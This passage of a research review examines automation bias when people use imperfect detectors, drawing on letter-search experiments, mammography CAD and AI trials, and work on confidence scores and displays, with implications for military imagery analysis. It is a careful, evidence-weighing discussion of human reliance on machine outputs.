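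Every model improved overall performance, and people reached 87% even with the one that was right only half the time. But people found a smaller share of the Ts the model missed than the unaided group found overall. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the same work, reports that both kinds of miss lowered accuracy at every level of model accuracy. The harm may be larger than the comparison with the unaided group suggests, because the people who saw the model's boxes held a Mechanical Turk qualification for consistently good work, which the unaided group did not need.

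The researchers dropped that requirement in the last three experiments, and people then caught between 19% and 51% of the Ts in images with no box, depending on the condition. Unaided participants caught 74%, but some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers screened people. They excluded anyone who scored below 60% or failed attention checks. A careless person working alone would usually score below 60%, but one who agreed with a model that was 70% accurate would pass. The rules removed 21 of 58 people from the unaided experiment but only about one in eight from the last three, so more of the careless people remained in the groups with boxes.

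Response times suggest that people missed many targets because they searched and failed to find them, rather than because they didn't search. When all of a model's errors were misses, people spent about as long on the images they got wrong as on those they got right. When the model drew false boxes, people's wrong answers were faster than their right ones, as expected if they accepted the box without checking. If the same is true of analysts, requiring them to open every unflagged image would recover only some of the missed targets.

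The third experiment also varied the mix of errors. With models that were 90% accurate, people caught 44% of the unmarked Ts when two thirds of the errors were false boxes, 36% when half were, and 26% when one third were. False boxes might have made people more suspicious and made them go back to the unmarked images. But the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and people whose model produced no false boxes caught 37%, which does not fit the pattern. It is plausible that false alarms reduce reliance on the machine, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

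### Does a better model make its misses harder to catch?

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* that as a model improves, people become less likely to search for what it has missed. The table above appears to support them, since people caught 66% of the unmarked Ts with the 70% model and 52% with the 90% model.

The results of the later experiments are less clear. In the third, when two thirds of the model's errors were misses, people caught 46% of the unmarked Ts with a 70% accurate model and 26% with a 90% accurate model. This drop was significant, but the other three conditions with misses showed smaller drops or none. In the fourth and fifth experiments, which also varied the instructions, people caught more of the unmarked Ts with the 90% model in five of six comparisons, although model accuracy had no significant effect.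 In a simple average over all eleven comparisons, people caught 40% with the 70% models and 37% with the 90% models. Matzen and colleagues therefore make the weaker claim in the 2024 paper that people found misses very difficult to detect under all conditions, and that the effect of model accuracy was less clear after the second experiment.

Even if the drop from 66% to 52% is real, people still missed fewer targets with the better model. They overlooked about 4 of the 12 Ts that the 70% model left unmarked, and about 2 of the 4 that the 90% model left unmarked. The danger is assuming that people will catch the same share of a good model's misses as of a poor model's.

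Gastelum and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold at which a model marks an object, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. That makes sense for the letter task, where checking a box takes a glance. It is less obviously right for a wide-area search in which two flags in three are already false and each may take minutes to resolve. Hurtado's proposal at NGA, that people review only the higher-confidence detections, would move the threshold the other way and leave more targets without a box. (In a small follow-up with photographs of cooling towers, wrong outputs did not lower the accuracy of nuclear experts.)

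### Rare targets

People also miss rare targets more often than common ones when no machine is involved. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) had four groups at Sandia do the letter search without boxes. Each person saw 1,000 images over about two hours, and a T appeared in 500, 100, 10 or 1 of them, depending on the group. As the researchers expected, people missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rarer. They cite earlier studies in which targets appeared in as few as 0.078% of images and people found less than 27% of the targets.

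Part of the explanation is a shift in the criterion, c, as someone who has seen hundreds of empty images becomes readier to say "no threat". Speed and colleagues found signs of this shift in a second experiment, in which 12 Sandia employees watched simulated videos of a guarded perimeter. The attacks were too easy to spot, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many attacks people would miss in practice.

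A detector creates its own rare-target problem because it flags most of the targets, leaving few in the unflagged images. In the invented search for launchers, 5% of all scenes contained a launcher, but only 0.6% of the unflagged ones did. Even an analyst who did not trust the detector at all would be looking for something about nine times rarer in the unflagged scenes than in the full set. A better detector would make the remaining launchers rarer still.

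In Sandia's second experiment, Ts also became rarer among the images without a box as the model became more accurate. The share of all images with a T was always 60%, but among those without a box it was 42% with the least accurate model, 25% with the 70% model, 8% with the 90% model and 4% with the most accurate one. The lower catch rate with the 90% model could therefore have come from greater trust in the model, from the rarity of Ts, or from both. Matzen and colleagues mention both explanations, but their design cannot separate them.

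Testing one more group would help separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of rare targets. With the 90% model, each person saw 48 images without a box, 4 of which contained a T. The researchers could show those 48 images to people who had not been told about a model. If these people also found about 52% of the Ts, rarity would be enough to explain the result. If they found 74%, like the unaided group, the difference would be due to the boxes. Measuring d′ and c without such a group would not separate the two explanations, because trust in the machine and experience of rare targets can both make people less willing to say "target".

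What an agency should do depends partly on whether analysts miss unflagged targets because they rely on the detector or because those targets are rare. Teaching analysts to distrust the detector might reduce their reliance on it, but it would not make targets in the unflagged images any more common.

### Unmarked targets in military scenes

In the letter task, no image had more than one T, so people were right to stop once they found it. Real scenes can contain a second target, and Yeh, Wickens and colleagues tested whether people still notice it. *Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) studied people wearing see-through helmet displays, which can draw a cue over the outside world. In this line of work, as Warden describes it, the display cued some of the targets people expected to find, but never a nuclear weapon, which was more important and less expected. The cues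 helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the weapon, an effect the researchers call attentional tunneling.

In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) tested 16 military personnel, who piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right 100% or 75% of the time. Yeh's doctoral dissertation on the same subject, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that when the cues were only partly reliable, people found more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object. This supports the idea that more reliable cues make people worse at finding what the cues leave out. The task is also much closer to military work than a search for letters is.

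More recently, Warden and colleagues studied how persuasive different cues are in augmented reality. They had 56 psychology students wear a headset and search a room for one of 48 objects made from toy blocks. An arrow pointed to the object, a small map showed its position, or a picture of it stayed on the display. For half of the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of the trials. On those trials, the target was not in the room, the cue indicated a similar object, and the correct response was to report the target missing. With the arrow, accuracy fell from 89% when the cue was right to 13% when it was wrong, compared with a fall from 80% to 43% with the picture.

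These are errors of commission, because there was no target to miss. Some were probably memory failures, because students with the arrow had to remember what the object looked like, while those with the picture could compare the two directly. Students were right only about 65% of the time even without a cue, but 13% is far lower, so most of the errors with the arrow probably came from following it. A cue that ends the search this effectively could also cause people to miss a second target.

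Warden tested that possibility in three experiments, on a desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. People looked for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and for a less expected, high-priority target, which never did. The high-priority target was unexpected whether or not the routine one had a cue, so comparing how often people missed it in those two conditions is a better test than comparing expected with unexpected targets. In each experiment, people missed it slightly more often when the routine target had a cue, but the difference was not significant even with the results pooled across 119 people (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 points more. High-priority targets appeared on so few trials that the experiments could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

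## What computer-aided detection in radiology showed

Breast screening is the best-documented parallel to the work that imagery analysts now do with software. Trained readers, many of them radiologists, search mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer, which few of the images show. Software marks suspicious areas, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Whether she had cancer usually becomes clear later, through a biopsy, a clear result at the next screening, or a cancer that appears between screenings. Researchers can therefore count what readers missed, which is seldom possible in intelligence work.

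Radiologists call this software computer-aided detection (CAD). In medical papers, "sensitivity" is the hit rate, not d′: the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls. "Specificity" is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall.

### CAD in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected mammograms. CAD then spread quickly, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. In 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

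Later evidence from everyday practice was discouraging. At seven US facilities that installed CAD between 1998 and 2002, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found per thousand mammograms hardly changed.

Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it in the same period. The 271 radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was significant, and the detection rate was 4.1 cancers per thousand examinations in both groups.

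The result was worse for CAD among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways. They found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, a significant difference. This comparison is more interesting because the radiologists were the same, but they often read with CAD at one site and without it at another, and the sites may have differed in other ways. They also used CAD for most of their work, so the unaided figure comes from 45,990 examinations, which would include only about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about it.

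The number of false marks helps explain why CAD did so little. Cancer was present in about one examination in 200, so it was ten times rarer than launchers in the invented satellite search. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, for every thousand women, CAD would help radiologists find one extra cancer but would also produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist has to dismiss nearly all the marks to read the examinations correctly, and can easily dismiss the useful one too.

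CAD looked better as a substitute for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a 2008 randomized trial, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. But none of these averages shows what readers did when the software was wrong.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Researchers at City University London wanted to know how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without CAD, which had no significant effect on average. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to answer the researchers' question.

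*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place on eleven, and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with CAD and recalled 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers then gave them to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%. All 39 readers worked in breast screening.

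| Percentage of decisions that were correct | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81 | 90 |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53 | 66 |
| Cancer, no marks | 21 | 46 |
| Healthy, with marks | 92 | 87 |
| Healthy, no marks | 94 | 88 |

Experienced judges thought six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

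The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The group with CAD also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Some of the difference may therefore be because the readers with CAD were generally more reluctant to recall anyone.

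As a rough check, the percentages can be converted to z-scores, as in signal detection theory. The two groups then differ by 0.3 to 0.4 in four of the rows, but by 0.7 for unmarked cancers. A general reluctance of the size seen in the other rows would have lowered the score on unmarked cancers from 46% to about 33%, but the actual score was 21%. The table is therefore fairly good evidence that missing marks did harm, but little evidence that misplaced marks did.

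Readers had some reason to find an unmarked case reassuring. The software averaged two marks per case, so a case with none stood out. Roughly one in seven unmarked cases was a cancer in the earlier trial, compared with one in three in the new set. The readers did not know about the change, and many seem not to have noticed it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful this time.

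Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked cases less thoroughly, while others saw an abnormality but dismissed it because the software had not marked it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%.

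Yet their eye movements changed very little. On those cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. In the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane uses the eye-tracking data to explain the missed cancers. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain why detections fell by nearly half. More likely, readers often looked at the cancer and dismissed it, though an average over the whole image cannot show whether they looked in the right place.

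The ten readers also did better with AI on 14 healthy cases that it had falsely marked, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. The AI gave each marked area a score from 0 to 100, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance, even on an area the AI had marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which the marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious there without AI, and two did with it. However, everyone read without AI first, so they might have recalled fewer women on a second reading anyway.

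AI can also draw radiologists' attention away from unmarked areas while improving their overall results. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested radiologists on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were better at telling cancer from non-cancer with AI, but they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

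Showing CAD marks only after readers have searched the mammogram may help. In laboratory experiments reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers this way than when the marks were there from the start, but they missed 11% of correctly marked cancers instead of 6%. Telling people to look first may not be enough, since Alberdi's readers had that instruction.

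### Who loses most

An average effect of zero can hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the British trial of 50 readers. With CAD, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancer from non-cancer detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the best six detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

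The second figure rests on about 90 decisions, and the researchers chose where to divide the readers and the cancers after seeing the results. Without CAD, the best six readers found 40% of the hard cancers, compared with 29% for the others. With CAD, the best six found about 26%. People picked for a high score tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing has changed. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that the readers who discriminated best had not found significantly more cancers overall, so luck in finding cancers is unlikely to account for the drop. That is a reasonable answer, but it isn't conclusive with only six readers.

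A firmer result is that the cancers people found hard were also hard for the software. CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. In the invented launcher search, the analyst's mistakes were unrelated to the detector's. If both instead tend to miss launchers in the same images, an analyst who searches the unflagged scenes will find fewer launchers than in that calculation.

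### Wrong categories

The errors described so far were mostly omissions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a negative result to one highly suggestive of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, twelve were deliberately wrong.

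| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got only five or six of the twelve right on average. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

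These figures don't show how often radiologists accepted wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who rejected one could still choose a different wrong category. The drop from about 80% also doesn't measure how much worse people did than they would have done alone, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column and wrong ones lowered those in the second. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed ratings of the same mammograms without any suggestion.

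Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When an AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19 of 30. The study had nine readers, so each group's result depends on a handful of people. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* found automation bias even among specialists. In its simulation, six breast radiologists showed the bias in 36% of the cases where the AI's advice was deliberately discordant.

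### The Swedish trial

All these experiments included far more machine errors than radiologists would see in a clinic. The best evidence about current AI in real screening is much more favorable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, AI sorted the examinations by estimated risk, sending those with a lower risk to one radiologist and the rest to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

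Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Earlier results from the same trial, summarized in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

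The rise in the hit rate is hard to interpret because, even in medicine, the count of targets present depends partly on how well people looked. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93, respectively, appeared between screenings. If the 80 or so extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, the gap between 82 and 93 should have been much larger. Many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, or perhaps never.

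The trial shows that this way of working beat the usual one at screening, but it does not show that radiologists resisted the AI's errors. Suppose there are 100 cancers, of which the AI marks 80. Without AI, radiologists would find 63 of those 80 and 11 of the other 20, or 74 in all. With AI, they find 74 of the 80 but only 7 of the other 20, or 81 in all. They find seven more cancers in total, even though they now miss four they would have found on their own. These numbers are invented, but they fit the trial's totals as well as numbers in which the AI's misses did not affect the radiologists.

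Sorting cases by AI score can also cause omissions. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist sees it instead of two, which reduces the chance of detection regardless of how much anyone trusts the AI. Cancer is also even rarer than usual among the cases that radiologist reads, which makes misses more likely, as in Sandia's searches for rare letters. To measure the harm from the AI's errors, researchers would have to compare how many of the cancers it scored low or left unmarked were found under each way of working.

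Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. In a trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to the trade publication DOTmed, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' concern that radiologists agreed too often with the AI's wrong flags and too seldom with its right ones.

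### From mammograms to satellite images

People with years of training can take an image the software has not marked as evidence that nothing is there. The mammography studies, which used working professionals and real images, agree with the Sandia letter searches on this point. An agency that introduces a detector should expect the same risk among its imagery analysts. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the cases, the software and how it displays its output.

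Unlike a tumor, a missile unit tries to avoid detection. It hides launchers under nets or puts out decoys, and it may learn what the software tends to miss. The missed launchers would then be the ones the enemy most wanted to protect. A detector that finds 90% of launchers in old images could do far worse against a unit that has adapted to it, and an analyst who skips the scenes it leaves unmarked would have no sign of the change.

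The images analysts see also vary more than mammograms do. A standard screening examination shows two views of each breast, and cancer looks much the same from one year to the next. Analysts see new vehicles, new camouflage, snow, and different sensors and viewing angles. The number of targets may also rise sharply in a crisis, which changes how likely a flag, or the lack of one, is to be right. The British readers kept the expectations they had formed on one set of mammograms when they moved to another, and didn't notice that the software was missing far more cancers. Analysts face the same problem whenever a detector is used on a new region or a new kind of target.

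Mistakes are also much easier to discover in medicine than in intelligence work. The Swedish researchers could follow women for two years and count the cancers that screening had missed. Intelligence agencies rarely have a comparable record of what was missed, and without one they cannot calculate the hit rate of their analysts, their software or the two together.

Agencies could still borrow Alberdi and colleagues' method. They could collect images whose contents they know, include many on which the detector failed, and have comparable analysts read them with and without its marks. Assigning the analysts at random would fix the main weakness of the original study. Some images could come from exercises in which friendly crews hide real vehicles, and others from past operations. But images from past operations would leave out every deception that nobody discovered, so analysts would probably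 do better on the test than in the field.

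## Confidence scores and other displays of uncertainty

A box on an image looks the same whether the object's score barely passed the software's threshold or passed it easily. Most detectors compute a score for every object they mark, so a display could show analysts which marks are doubtful. To reduce automation bias, such a display has to lead people to reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones.

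### What a score of 0.90 means

A typical image classifier computes a number for each possible label, such as launcher, truck or background, and rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. The software often displays the largest number as its confidence score. This procedure doesn't guarantee that 90% of the objects with a score of 0.90 have the right label, even though the score looks like a probability. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, cites 2017 research showing that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated. Their high-confidence predictions are often wrong, and some of their low-confidence ones are right.

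Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that prove correct. To check it, developers collect the test detections that scored about 0.90 and count how many were right. If only 70 out of 100 were, they can display 0.70 instead. This correction doesn't change how the detections rank, so it doesn't make the classifier better at telling launchers from trucks. It also holds only on average, so detections that share a displayed score could be right 95% of the time on open ground and 75% of the time among trees.

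### Correcting a score for rare targets

Even a perfectly calibrated score becomes misleading when targets are rarer in the field than in the test set. Suppose half of the test images contained launchers, and 90% of the images that scored 0.90 were among them. The odds of a launcher at that score were 9 to 1. To carry the score over to a new area, multiply its odds by the change in how common launchers are:

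odds in the field = odds from the score × (odds of a target in the field ÷ odds of a target in the test set)

In the test set, the odds of a launcher before looking at the score were 1 to 1. If 5% of scenes in the field contain one, the odds there are 1 to 19. The score is nine times as likely for a scene with a launcher as for one without, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 9/28, or about 32%. The same share of flags was right in the invented satellite search, because that detector's flags had the same ninefold ratio.

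| Score, calibrated on a test set with 50% targets | Chance of a target if 5% of scenes hold one | Chance if 0.5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 83% |

At a base rate of 5%, an analyst would need a score of about 0.994 to be 90% sure of a launcher. With a fixed cutoff, as in the proposal at NGA that people review only the higher-confidence outputs, the share of correct detections among those passed would therefore vary greatly between regions where launchers are more or less common.

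The correction assumes that launchers and other objects look the same in the field as they did in the test set, and that only their proportions differ. Decoys and unfamiliar trucks break that assumption. The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which someone has to estimate. A score of 0.90 corresponds to about a 16% chance that a launcher is present if launchers are in 2% of scenes, and a 50% chance if they are in 10%. The display should show whether the software has already made the correction, because an analyst who knows that launchers are rare might otherwise discount the score a second time.

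### Numbers, words and frequencies

A display can express uncertainty as a percentage, a phrase such as "highly confident" or a frequency such as "3 in 10". Gardony et al. favor frequencies, which communicate uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. A reader who sees "3 in 10" may also ask what the ten cases are. "About 3 in 10 detections like this one in this region are launchers" is harder to misread than "0.90".

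After interpreting the confidence score, the analyst has to combine it with what the image shows. If the two are independent, their odds multiply. With corrected odds of 9 to 19 and a shape four times as likely to come from a launcher as from something else, the odds become 36 to 19, or 65%. The score should count for more when the image reveals less. People seem to be bad at weighing the two. Entin, MacMillan and Serfaty (1994), in *Human fusion of image and numeric information in machine-aided target recognition*, fitted a model of this kind to observed detection rates. They concluded that operators did not appropriately adjust how much they relied on the numbers when the quality of the numbers changed relative to that of the image.

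*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results on whether showing an aid's confidence helps. In one by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw a continuously updated graph of an icing aid's confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots said that they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. Bartlett and McCarley had people use an aid to judge whether images had more blue or more orange dots. Showing the aid's certainty as a numeric rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 did not improve their use of it.

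### A well-calibrated label that did not help

Tatasciore and colleagues ran an experiment with 131 undergraduates. In each of 200 simulated missions, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, and an aid recommended one of them. The recommendation was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a label stating that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate, and students learned after every mission whether the aid had been right.

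| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 88% | 73% |
| With labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The students clearly used the labels, deciding faster and agreeing with the aid more often when its confidence was labelled high, whether or not it was right. Sensitivity (d′) hardly differed between the two labels, while the criterion moved from −0.23 to −0.53. Over all missions, the labels did not significantly change how often the students accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice.

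The labels could not have helped the students much. In a signal detection calculation, a perfect decision maker with the students' average d′ of about 2 would accept 94% of right advice and reject 67% of wrong advice without labels. With labels, they would still accept 94% of right advice and would reject 72% of wrong advice. They would do this by being *less* critical of highly confident advice than the students were, rejecting only about 46% of it when it was wrong, because such advice is rarely wrong. A good confidence display therefore makes people most likely to accept errors made with high confidence, which would benefit an enemy who finds a decoy that scores 0.99.

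### Several ranked candidates

The software can list several possible labels instead of attaching a number to one. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) compared the two approaches in the experiment with marked silhouettes mentioned earlier. See and colleagues describe three versions of the aid, all of which let participants call up information about any object the aid had marked. The first showed the closest matching target, the second added a confidence rating to that match, and the third showed the three closest matches in order. Each version marked 90% of the targets, along with either 10% or 40% of the other objects.

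With the more accurate aid, people did best when they saw three ranked matches. With the less accurate one, the same list gave the worst results of the three displays, probably because every match came from a set of targets. If the aid has correctly marked a target but is unsure which kind it is, a list helps the person find the right answer. If it has marked a harmless object, all three matches are wrong and the list has no option for "not a target". This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a list of candidates should include "none of these".

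Even the "inaccurate" aid was quite good by field standards. About half of the objects were targets, so roughly 69% of its marks were right, compared with 32% in the wide-area search. If only 5% of the objects had been targets, the same error rates would have made only about 11% of its marks right. If a ranked list already does badly when 69% of the marks are right, an agency should be wary of using one for wide-area detections.

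Entin and Entin (1997) followed up with only the second version, which showed the closest match with a confidence rating. People were again more accurate with the aid than without it, but took about 25% longer to decide. See and colleagues suggest that calling up the extra information took time. The delay may be acceptable for one important target, but not for each of the millions of detections that NGA's models produce. The follow-up also had no version without a rating, so it can't show whether the rating contributed to the gain in accuracy.

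### Graded highlighting

Instead of drawing all-or-nothing boxes, software can shade an image according to its scores. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, compared this "soft highlighting" with boxes, or "hard highlighting". They expected soft highlighting to guide the eye without suggesting, as boxes do, that the rest of the image was empty.

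In Kneusel and Mozer's first experiment, 25 online workers searched a grid of 100 handwritten digits for ten 2s. Simulated classifiers of varying quality darkened the likely 2s and lightened the other digits. Better classifiers consistently led to faster searches. Even a very weak one, with a d′ of only 0.75, seemed to help. Halfway through the 15-second trials, people had found 54% of the targets with it and 49% without any highlighting. Random shading gave 51%, which was not significantly different from either figure, and Kneusel and Mozer admit they searched the data for effects. In a second experiment with a single target, each extra digit added about 30 milliseconds to the search without highlighting, 21 with a weak classifier and 16 with a better one.

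In the first experiment, Kneusel and Mozer did not find that people fell behind on the paler targets after finding the dark 2s. This is encouraging, because making a target paler could have led people to miss it. But unlike an analyst searching an image for launchers, the participants knew how many targets there were, so they had a reason to keep looking after finding eight or nine of the ten.

These experiments provide less evidence about commission errors. A digit is easy to recognize once someone looks at it, and clicking on a wrong one had no effect, so highlighting could change where people looked but was unlikely to make them mistake a 3 for a 2. Later experiments in the series used natural images, including overhead imagery, and a real neural network. Kneusel and Mozer conclude that, across the whole series, soft highlighting produced better joint performance than boxes. That makes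 it one of the more promising displays for search, though detecting real targets faster does not mean that people also reject false ones.

Research in radiology offers some support for displaying confidence scores. Kneusel and Mozer cite work in which readers could ask a CAD system for a suspiciousness score at any location they chose, and discriminated better than with ordinary CAD marks. This display also makes readers examine the image before they see a score, which may account for part of the benefit.

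### Stating how reliable the system is

An agency can also tell analysts how often the system is right overall, as Setter and colleagues recommended. They found that when the software's marks were more reliable, the twelve Israeli radar analysts had more hits but also more false alarms. The analysts were evidently more willing to follow a better system, including when it was wrong.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested the effect of telling people how an automated target recognition (ATR) system tends to err. At Dalhousie University in Canada, 70 people, most of them of student age, used the system to search sonar images, half of which contained a naval mine. The ATR was right on 83% of images at both of its settings, but its mix of errors differed. On the low setting, it falsely flagged 6 of the 50 empty images and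 missed 11 of the 50 mines. On the high setting, it falsely flagged 12 and missed 5. Knocton and colleagues told only half of the participants which setting was in use and what its false-alarm rate was.

Informed participants trusted the ATR more and were about equally ready to report a mine on both settings, while uninformed participants reported mines more readily on the high setting. The information did not improve participants' ability to tell mines from other objects. After practice, participants were 84% accurate without the ATR and 81% or 82% accurate with it, so trusting it more had no obvious advantage.

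The wording of the disclosure shows how hard it is to state reliability clearly. Participants on the high setting were told to expect a false alarm on 24% of "the trials", but the ATR falsely flagged 24% of the *empty* images, which was 12% of all images. Some 21% of the ATR's flags were false. An analyst deciding whether to believe a flag needs this last figure, which also changes the most when mines become rare. At a base rate of 5%, about 84% of the flags on the same setting would be false.

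The same problem could be deadly in combat identification. In one type of system, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. A soldier who doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose 20% of friends fail to answer and no enemies answer. If the soldier meets as many enemies as friends, 83% of the people who don't answer are enemies. If there are ten friends for every enemy, only 33% are. Telling soldiers that the transponder works 80% of the time would not be enough to prevent them from shooting their own side, because the risk also depends on the ratio of friends to enemies.

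Researchers have used simulations of such a system to test whether information about its reliability helps people rely on it more appropriately. They also explored using response bias (the criterion) to measure reliance, which makes sense because a soldier should become more willing to shoot as silence becomes a better sign of an enemy. In their review of earlier work on automated aids, Knocton and colleagues report that people who knew an aid's reliability relied on it more appropriately, while those who didn't formed unrealistic expectations. Still, the West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for an "extensively tested" adviser that was no better than the other one. A reliability statement can also do harm if it is out of date or describes different conditions.

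### What operators ask for

People who use these systems often want a numerical confidence score. In the late 1990s, the US Air Force tested an ATR designed to recognize missile launchers aboard JSTARS, a radar aircraft that tracked vehicles on the ground. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) drew on questionnaires from four operators and one engineer's observations of an 11-hour flight. All four operators gave confidence levels the highest rating for importance, and three asked for them to appear with the ATR's label. One wanted something simple, "like 60, 70, 80%".

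The software already displayed a probability, but in a separate window that operators had to open. On a five-point scale, they rated that window's effect on their awareness of the situation at an average of 4.0, compared with 4.75 for the boxes. The three who rated workload thought the window added slightly to it. They may have wanted the same information in a more convenient place.

The request is reasonable, but Riegler and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure accuracy. The operator who asked for a simple percentage, and thought it necessary for targeting decisions, also reported having no training in identifying targets from this imagery. Someone who can't check the label against the image has good reason to want a score but little else to rely on, so a badly calibrated score would do the most damage in that situation.

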